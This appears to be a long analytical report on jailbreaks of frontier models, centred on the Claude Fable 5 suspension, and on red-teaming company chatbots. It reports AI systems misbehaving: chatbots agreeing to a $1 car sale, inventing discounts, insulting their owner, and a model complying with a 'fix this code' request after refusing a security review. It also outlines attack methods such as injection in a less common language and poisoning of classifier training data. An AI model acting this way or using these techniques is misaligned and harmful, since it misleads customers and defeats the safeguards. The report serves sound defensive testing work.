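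This makes the speed of OpenAI's response very important. OpenAI says it tries to reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix it and test the fix, and that its automated attacks continue after launch. A jailbreak that took six hours of expert work is of little use to an attacker if OpenAI can fix it within a day and ban the people using it, but thousands of people could use it if it circulates privately for months. OpenAI's description of its account controls gives no figures for how quickly it catches someone using a jailbreak.

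A company can also limit who gets the riskiest abilities. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 in a preview before its general release, and it reserves the most sensitive cyber functions for vetted users. The Decoder noted in its report on GPT-5.5 that Anthropic was still restricting Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar hacking skills, to a small group. Restricting access means fewer people can look for a jailbreak or use one, but it also keeps the model from defenders who haven't been given access.

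## The release, suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 after thousands of hours of red-teaming but, like OpenAI, still expected people to jailbreak its model. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users until 1 July. Anthropic accepted that researchers had got past one of its safeguards, but argued that they had obtained nothing dangerous.

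### Testing before the launch

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to trusted members of Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme, and Fable 5 went to everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the public the same abilities.

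Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, several private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. An external bug bounty also produced none in more than 1,000 hours. However, Anthropic said at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. In a static test, an outside partner sent harmful requests about cyber attacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

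If testers find universal jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, the rule of three suggests that 1,000 hours without one means finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. AISI found one in GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the testers of Anthropic's older classifiers needed 27 hours on average. But a bounty participant may get much less done in an hour than an AISI expert, and AISI's early progress suggests that a specialist team could have been much faster. Anthropic also doesn't say how many narrower jailbreaks the testers found.

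### Classifiers, fallback and the safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic trains them from written rules, as it did in its earlier trials. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8.

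In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), because Anthropic can't yet tell which users have a legitimate reason to ask. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large fraction. Benign work, such as debugging or fixing known flaws, should normally get through.

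Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these a "safety margin". Classifiers that block everything that looks slightly suspicious are less likely to miss a well-disguised attack. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Anthropic uses the margin to distinguish three degrees of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the safeguards would normally block but that is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. For example, a shop might forbid its chatbot to discuss prices at all, just to be safe. A customer who gets it to repeat a price from the shop's website has found a minor jailbreak. A trick that gets a discount on one kind of lamp would be a narrow harmful jailbreak, and one that gets any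 discount on any item would be universal.

A larger safety margin can therefore lead to more reported jailbreaks. With a smaller margin, the chatbot would have answered some of the same requests, and nobody would have called the answers jailbreaks. The number of reports is a poor measure of how well the safeguards work unless we also know what people got from the model.

### The public claims

The first public claim of a jailbreak, unrelated to Amazon, came shortly after the launch from Pliny, a jailbreaker who had quickly broken many OpenAI releases. He announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had used several AI agents together to get information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt. Schneier (2026),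 in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the restrictions as broken.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny hadn't really jailbroken its safety systems. It said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models and doesn't disable the separate classifiers. It also said that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

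This dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. If Pliny got the model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused, many people would call even a mundane answer a jailbreak. Anthropic counts only attacks that get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. The system prompt matters less because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

Some of the screenshots could show responses from Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier flags a request, but Anthropic didn't specify the model in its published reply. The company's review of recent use relied on records that only it can see. Pliny claimed a jailbreak within days, as usually happens with a major launch, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he got any of the material Anthropic had tried hardest to block.

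### The Amazon report and the suspension

The export controls followed a separate report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called US officials about the report on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

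Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

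The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that sent the model a short message every minute and got its first error at 9:59 p.m.

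Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has designed bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked it to repair the code, and it complied. With several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

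Moussouris argues that this wasn't a bypass, because defenders need to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day. Fortune (2026) reports that she considered the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report, and Anthropic chose her. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her, according to an extract that Willison (2026) quotes.

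Anthropic later described a case that sounds more serious, in which Fable 5 wrote code showing how a flaw could be exploited. This may be one of the scripts that Moussouris describes, because checking a repair can require triggering the original flaw. But Anthropic's stated policy is to block the automatic generation of exploits, which it classes as high-risk. The company calls the finding a borderline case for its safeguards and puts it in the minor category. Without the report itself, we can't tell how close the code came to a usable attack.

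Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the controls. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. He also warned that the government could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

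### Could weaker models have done the same?

Anthropic's main defence is that an attacker could have got the same results from other models. After the suspension, the company gave weaker models the same tasks. It says that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws in the Amazon report. It also asked eight models to reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and all of them did, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

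If these results are right, the outputs in the report gave an attacker almost nothing new. A recall would then have done little to prevent attacks that used those outputs, since people could still use the other models. Anthropic also says the other models found the flaws without a jailbreak.

However, the results don't establish what else the technique might unlock. The researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted, so a weaker model might find them easily or even remember some from its training. Testing whether the technique gave access to Mythos 5's special abilities would require flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but reports no test of this kind.

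The government seems to have been worried about those abilities. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. Showing that weaker models can find simple flaws doesn't fully answer that concern. But the government hasn't published evidence that the technique worked on anything harder, and its order to Anthropic gave no details.

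The word "could" also leaves unclear how often the weaker models succeeded. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A tester could then say the model can find the flaw, although a model that finds it every time would be much more useful. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the models made or whether it told them where to look.

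Nobody outside Anthropic has published a replication of the comparison. Moussouris agrees that any capable model should be able to do this kind of work, but she describes reading the report, not testing the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* restates the company's results. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, neither confirms nor disputes them.

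Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would suggest that CAISI did not see the Amazon technique as a sign of generally weak safeguards. But we have the verdict secondhand from Anthropic, without success rates, hours of work or a description of the attacks. It also concerns only the safeguards, so it doesn't confirm the comparison with weaker models.

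### An independent test that missed the problem

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an outside study, helps to explain how Fable 5 could do well in tests and still comply with the Amazon researchers. The study used automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judge models rated the answer harmful. It almost certainly covers the launch version of Fable 5, because it dates from June, when the public had access to the model for only a few days.

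Static disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, worked in 0.04% of attempts on Fable 5. TAP, the adaptive tree search, succeeded on 6.1% of requests to Fable 5 and 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8.

For cybersecurity requests, TAP succeeded 83 times against Opus 4.8 (11.4%) but only three times against Fable 5 (0.4%). This is the best independent evidence that Fable 5 strongly resisted openly harmful cyber requests. Fable 5 was much easier to jailbreak on subjects outside the classifiers' main targets. TAP succeeded 13.7% of the time on child safety and 10.2% of the time on ethical and social harms such as abusive language.

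The low cyber figure may not apply to Anthropic's website, where Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests. TAP often succeeded against Opus 4.8, so a user who fails to get malware from Fable 5 might still get it from Opus 4.8, although that model is less capable.

Franco's attackers disguised requests for things like malware and phishing, while the Amazon researchers started with a request that looks like ordinary programming. A test built only from openly harmful requests can miss the Amazon researchers' approach, because someone must first notice that a permitted task can produce something the developer wants to block. Searching for universal jailbreaks can also miss it, since a tester may discard a technique that works only on a few simple flaws.

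### Over 99% on one technique

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. News reports, including *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), prominently reported the figure.

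Like OpenAI's retest of its best jailbreak of GPT-5.6, this result is for a known attack. Anthropic had the report, trained the classifier to stop the technique and then measured how often it succeeded. The figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop someone who knows about it and looks for another way to ask.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much the wording varied. By the rule of three, even a perfect result would need about 300 independent attempts to support a rate of at least 99%. Amazon's red team worked with Anthropic on the new safeguards, which Herzog says further reduce the risk of misuse. Her statement gives no figures, and Amazon has a commercial interest in selling the model.

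The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but doesn't say how many. The number could be large because few programmers are attackers. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would then block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one.

A flagged user usually gets a worse answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. But if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, Opus 4.8 can find the flaws described in the Amazon report and write the same demonstration. The new classifier would then do little to keep those outputs from an attacker. It could still be worthwhile if the same technique would have worked on harder flaws that only Fable 5 can find, a possibility Anthropic's comparison did not rule out.

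Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. She titled a later post on her company's blog "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

Anthropic has since relaxed some of its other restrictions. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. The size of the reduction suggests the launch version had blocked many harmless questions. The company says users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions, and healthcare professionals will get more help with clinical tasks. Professional work in areas such as virology still goes to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

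### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informative), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

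Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack does it work on? | A single flaw | Many different ones |
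| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or that the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewers stop scoring and rate the finding CJS-0.

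Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been high. The breadth score would have been zero if the technique found only Log4Shell, and higher if it also found other flaws. The remaining two scores would have depended on how much skill the technique required and who knew about it. Reviewers could have raised the level whatever the total, because a new, critical flaw in widely used software is dangerous even if the jailbreak that revealed it is narrow.

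If someone used the same jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, it would rate CJS-0, even though the model would do exactly the same thing. Every security scanner can now detect the flaw, so the attacker's capability gain would be zero and the other scores wouldn't count.

The Amazon finding would probably also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. The technique is easy and now public, but neither fact would affect the rating, which would depend almost entirely on Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models. A reviewer who tested a dangerous jailbreak only on simple flaws could give it the lowest rating. To use the scale fairly, reviewers need to test a technique on hard tasks as well as on the tasks its discoverer tried.

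The baseline also rises as other companies release more capable models, so a jailbreak that would be serious today might be considered harmless in a year, even if the developer never fixes it. This makes sense for a single jailbreak, since an attacker could use another model instead. But if every developer compares its model with its rivals' models, each could call its own jailbreaks harmless while all of the models become more dangerous.

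Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism. Herzog welcomed it as a first structure for rating and responding to such problems, but did not say that Amazon would use it. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. If independent reviewers scored the same reports without seeing Anthropic's ratings, we could learn whether the scale gives consistent results when Anthropic isn't rating jailbreaks of its own model.

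## Testing a company chatbot before release

Most companies with a chatbot on their website build it on a model rented from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer may have spent months testing whether the model will help someone build a weapon, but it hasn't checked whether the model will follow a particular shop's refund policy, which only the company building the chatbot can test.

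### The $1 car and the swearing chatbot

In December 2023, a chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in California agreed to sell a new car for $1. Fullpath, a marketing software company, supplied the chatbot. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the incident to Chris White, a software engineer who was looking at cars when he noticed the words "powered by ChatGPT". He asked the chatbot for computer code, the least car-related thing he could think of, and got it. His screenshots spread, and other people joined in. One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to call every offer legally binding, however ridiculous, then offered $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe. According to VentureBeat, the list price started at $58,195.

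Business Insider's reporter pointed out that the deal wasn't legally binding, so the dealer didn't lose a car. It was without its chatbot for a while, though, and got a lot of unwanted publicity. VentureBeat reports similar incidents at other dealerships that used the same software, some of which also disabled their chatbots.

In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023), who runs Fullpath, defends the product, writing that he counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and that 99% of them failed. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot* quotes a statement in which Fullpath said that all of the more than 3,000 attempts to "hack" the chat had failed. The company may have counted only leaks of dealership data as successful hacks. Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that the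 chatbot often refused, but the totals are Fullpath's own.

If the 99% figure is right, about 30 attempts succeeded, and a handful of screenshots was enough to cause the embarrassment. A 1% success rate per attempt would look respectable in a benchmark.

Ordinary testing would very probably have caught the first failure, because White's request was plain and seems to have worked straight away. Even at the 1% success rate that Horwitz's figures imply, a static suite of 300 independent prompts would very likely have found a failure. The $1 deal needed slightly more imagination, but Bakke's method of giving the chatbot a new rule to follow was the basis of the DAN prompts, which had been public for a year.

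The day after White's conversation, Fullpath learned of the problem from an automatic alert about unusual traffic. It quickly released an update that recognised and banned pranksters. The Autopian's reporter then tried to buy a car for $1 through another dealer's chatbot, which refused. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1*, a weaker source, reports that a user got round an early fix by getting the chatbot to treat him as a famous person who was entitled to a free car. If so, retesting with only the first trick would have made the fix look complete.

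The following month, Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, was trying to find a missing parcel. The delivery company DPD's chatbot couldn't help or put him through to a person, so he asked it for a joke. It then wrote a poem about how useless it was, called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world", and swore when he asked it to. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the conversation took about ten minutes. According to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, Beauchamp's post about the conversation had a million views within 24 hours.

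DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before, switched off the AI part of the chatbot, and seemed to have it back online by the Monday. The company said it had used AI in its chat for years. If the update was to blame, a thorough test at the original launch wouldn't have caught the error. DPD could probably have found it by rerunning a fixed suite of 20 requests for swearing and insults after the update.

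### Later cases, with and without an attacker

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had more serious failures between late 2025 and early 2026. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that researchers got Rufus to list places to get dangerous chemicals and to suggest ways for minors to buy alcohol. In the test that produced the list, Rufus had refused to help find an ordinary item of clothing. Reddit users worked out that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude, and said that only a simple keyword filter kept people from using it as a free general-purpose assistant. These attacks were jailbreaks, since the users were the attackers, although the article calls them prompt injection.

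A static suite of harmful requests would have covered chemicals and alcohol, but it might still have missed the failures if every request used the obvious words. A keyword filter would block those requests and let reworded ones through. An adaptive tester would probably have tried rewording within minutes.

Viral reports of chatbot failures can be false. Fast Company reported on a claim that a McDonald's chatbot would write code for anyone who asked. A source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. Chipotle faced a nearly identical claim, and its spokesperson said its chatbot did not use generative AI and could not write code. A company that keeps full logs can check such a claim before apologising or switching anything off.

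A chatbot can also cost a company money when nobody is attacking it. Guessing Headlights' *How a BMW Dealer's Mistake Showed the Pitfalls of AI Chatbots*, relaying a CBC News report, describes a Toronto dealership whose representative "Quinn" texted a customer to arrange a buy-back of his 2021 BMW. The offer nearly covered what he still owed, but the dealership withdrew it and said an AI chatbot had made a mistake. In *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, Hughes (2026) thought the price was fair. A jailbreak test wouldn't cover this failure, because the customer did nothing unusual.

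The case most similar to the shop in the first section comes from an anonymous Reddit post that nobody seems to have verified. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* retells the post, in which a customer of a small British business talked its chatbot into a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80% and placed an order worth more than £8,000. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer threatened to take him to court.

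### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations. It describes experience and case studies but gives no success rates or comparison group, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

Their main advice for a company like the shop is to test the whole application. In one operation, the team found that an AI system for processing videos relied on outdated video software. An attacker could have gained access to internal systems by uploading a specially made file. No jailbreak test of the model could have found this flaw, because it was outside the model. In another, the testers combined several weaknesses. They used prompt injection in a less common language to discover the application's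 internal functions, then a second injection to produce a script that ran those functions and extracted private data.

Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends attacking customer-service chatbots by hand and earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties. Many of these chatbots can e-mail a customer a transcript of the chat. Some didn't properly check who was asking, so De Ceukelaire could make them send a fraudulent message to someone else from the company's own address. The inadequate identity check was in the software around the model, which only had to write an e-mail as it normally would.

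Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the possible damage and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. This saves effort, because the same model is far riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. It also lets testers skip some tests, such as encoded attacks on a small model that can't read encoded text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handmade techniques often worked as well as gradient attacks, and sometimes better.

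The team built PyRIT, a free program that generates variations of prompts, runs known attacks such as PAIR and TAP, and scores the responses. It can also repeat a prompt many times to estimate how often a failure occurs. But Bullwinkel and colleagues still needed people to decide which risks mattered, design attacks on whole systems, and recognise new kinds of harm. They found that language models were unreliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so they asked specialists to do it. People also had to judge how a chatbot's replies might affect someone who was grieving or thinking about self-harm.

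Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to get it. They therefore have testers play ordinary users as well as attackers, which might have exposed the problem at the BMW dealership.

### Does every chatbot need testing?

These incidents show why companies should test chatbots before release. White got his code with one request, and Beauchamp's attempt took ten minutes. A staff member could have found both problems in an hour, at far less cost than the publicity.

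Adaptive testing costs much more than a fixed test suite, but the exact cost is hard to find out. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public red-teaming exercises, mostly by large AI companies, none of which had disclosed its full cost. Crowdworkers and event participants typically spent 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months before release, which a small retailer can't afford.

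Feffer and colleagues also worry that red-teaming can give false assurance. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the company to withhold the model. The companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes worked. Testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get and may have left harder ones untouched. Feffer and colleagues say it verges on "security theater" when companies and governments treat red-teaming, which is vaguely defined, as an answer to every risk.

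That criticism is about how companies use the results. Feffer and colleagues still report that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions for each exercise, including which version the testers will attack, how much risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's, and who must fix the problems they find. A company that answers these questions in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

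A shop also has an advantage over the companies in that study, because it can check its payment records to see whether its chatbot paid a refund that the policy forbids. Harms such as hate speech are much harder to judge, because people can reasonably disagree about them. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms of this kind.

A company can limit what its chatbot is able to do instead of testing it more. Chipotle's chatbot, for example, couldn't have written code no matter how users asked. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model which receives untrusted text may produce any output, and will reveal any private information it has been given. On that assumption, the shop should keep other customers' data away from the model and have ordinary software check every refund. These limits work even against attacks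 that no tester has imagined, but they make the chatbot less useful and don't stop it from swearing or making a false promise.

The amount of testing should therefore depend on what the chatbot can do. A fixed test suite and an afternoon of jailbreak attempts by staff are probably enough for a chatbot that only answers questions from a help page. One that can spend money or open customers' accounts needs an adaptive tester as well.

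### Fixing jailbreaks after they appear

Another alternative to extensive testing is to accept that some jailbreaks will get through, and to fix them quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this could work. It assumed that a company can spot a successful jailbreak afterwards, for instance by reviewing its logs, even if not in time to stop the answer.

The researchers used six kinds of attack, including role-play with altered rules, ciphers, and conversations that lead gradually to a forbidden subject. They showed the defender as little as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each kind of attack, applying the same trick to different harmful requests. The researchers call this step proliferation. They used the variations, along with harmless messages, to update the defence in five different ways:

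- writing text patterns that match the attacks
- training the classifier that checks users' messages
- training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the messages
- showing the existing classifier the most similar known attacks each time it checks a message
- adding a protective text to the user's prompt

The researchers tested the updated defences on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Training the main classifier worked best. With one example of each attack, this cut the average success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as the same trick with a different cipher. About 1.3% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier on the full set of variations, compared with about 12% when they trained it on copies of the single example. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly.

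This is much better than patching one prompt at a time, which failed against random typos in 2023. However, the researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was adapting to the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might find ways to exploit it, and say that it suits harms that build up over many small failures. It is therefore better suited to a shop, which can lose one £30 refund and then fix the problem, than to a developer whose chatbot might give out instructions for a biological weapon, which can't be taken back.

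Later studies support the case for updating classifiers. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a fixed version of Llama Guard on three types of attack that the researchers treated as new to it. The classifier detected 50% of attacks of one type, 20% of another and 12% of the third. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used to update its commercial classifier since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and concentrate on the side, harmful or harmless, where the current classifier makes more mistakes. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

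The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff having to take over. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the company decided when a threat counted as dealt with. The update time also seems to be measured from when staff confirm the threat, which could be long after an attacker first used it.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers without human involvement, but such automation carries a risk. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses rapid response in its safeguards, and show that an attacker can use prompt injection to slip misleading examples into such a system's training data. By corrupting only 1% of the data, an attacker could make the classifier block up to 100% of certain harmless messages or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a chosen feature. A shop that updates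 its filter automatically should therefore rerun its static suite, including the harmless requests, before the new filter goes live. The suite might still miss a weakness that appears only with the attacker's chosen feature, so someone should also check the new training examples.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with systemic risk. By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The company that develops the model must carry out and document the testing, so a shop that rents the model doesn't have this duty. The Act calls for up-to-date methods but sets no maximum attack success rate.

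The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These rules don't apply yet. When they do, providers will have to test a system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, and make it resistant to people who try to exploit its weaknesses. A jailbreak test is an obvious way to check a chatbot's resistance, although the Act doesn't prescribe one.

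An ordinary customer-service chatbot is in neither group. The main duty in the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the chatbot handles personal data, the EU's data protection law also requires security measures suited to the risk, with regular testing where appropriate. This testing could well include checking whether one customer can access another's orders.

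In the United States, the main federal guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risks, and its 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends red-teaming, including tests for prompt injection. The guidance is broader than the EU's testing rules because it covers any organisation that uses generative AI, including the shop. Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red-teaming in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

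A company with no duty to test its chatbot may still have to pay for the chatbot's mistakes. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost when a chatbot invents a policy. Some laws also regulate customer service itself. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back. The rule doesn't require testing, but it addresses the problem that led Beauchamp to start playing with DPD's chatbot.

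### A test plan for a chatbot that gives refunds

Suppose the shop from the first section now wants its chatbot to issue refunds of up to £50 without staff approval. The shop expects 20,000 conversations a month. The numbers below are illustrative.

The shop first sets limits in its payment software that the chatbot can't change. The software allows refunds only to logged-in customers, for their own orders, and to the original card. Once the chatbot has refunded £1,000 in a day, the software holds all further refunds until a member of staff has reviewed them. It also holds any order at an unusual price for staff approval.

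The shop then lists the harms it cares about, gives each a test budget, and decides what result would prevent a release. It does this before anyone sees a result, so nobody can change the threshold afterwards.

| Harm | Static suite, run on every version | Adaptive tester's budget | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund that the policy forbids | 100 prompts | 10 hours | No success |
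| Access to another customer's data | 100 prompts | 10 hours | No success |
| A false promise about a price or discount | 100 prompts | 5 hours | No static success, and no adaptive success in the first 2 hours |
| Insults, dangerous advice or unrelated work | 100 prompts | 2 hours | At most 2 static successes and no dangerous advice |
| Refusal of a legitimate request | 200 ordinary requests | None | At most 4 refusals |

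The adaptive tester knows the system prompt and the refund rules, and sees the chatbot's replies. At £100 an hour, 27 hours cost £2,700. Payment and access records show whether the first two harms occurred, and a person reads the replies to check for the others.

In the first round, none of the 100 refund prompts works. After three hours, the tester finds a way to get a second refund for an item that staff have already refunded by phone. This works because the payment software checks only the chatbot's own refunds. She also gets a false discount through the price-match policy after 40 minutes. In the static suite, eight of the 100 prompts for insults, dangerous advice or unrelated work succeed. The shop can't release this version under its own rules, but it can claim to have found two serious weaknesses that the static suite alone would have missed.

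The shop corrects the payment software, has the chatbot take prices only from its price list, and adds a filter for unrelated requests. It reruns the static suite and replays the tester's attacks, all of which now fail. The shop then pays a second tester another £2,700 to look for new attacks.

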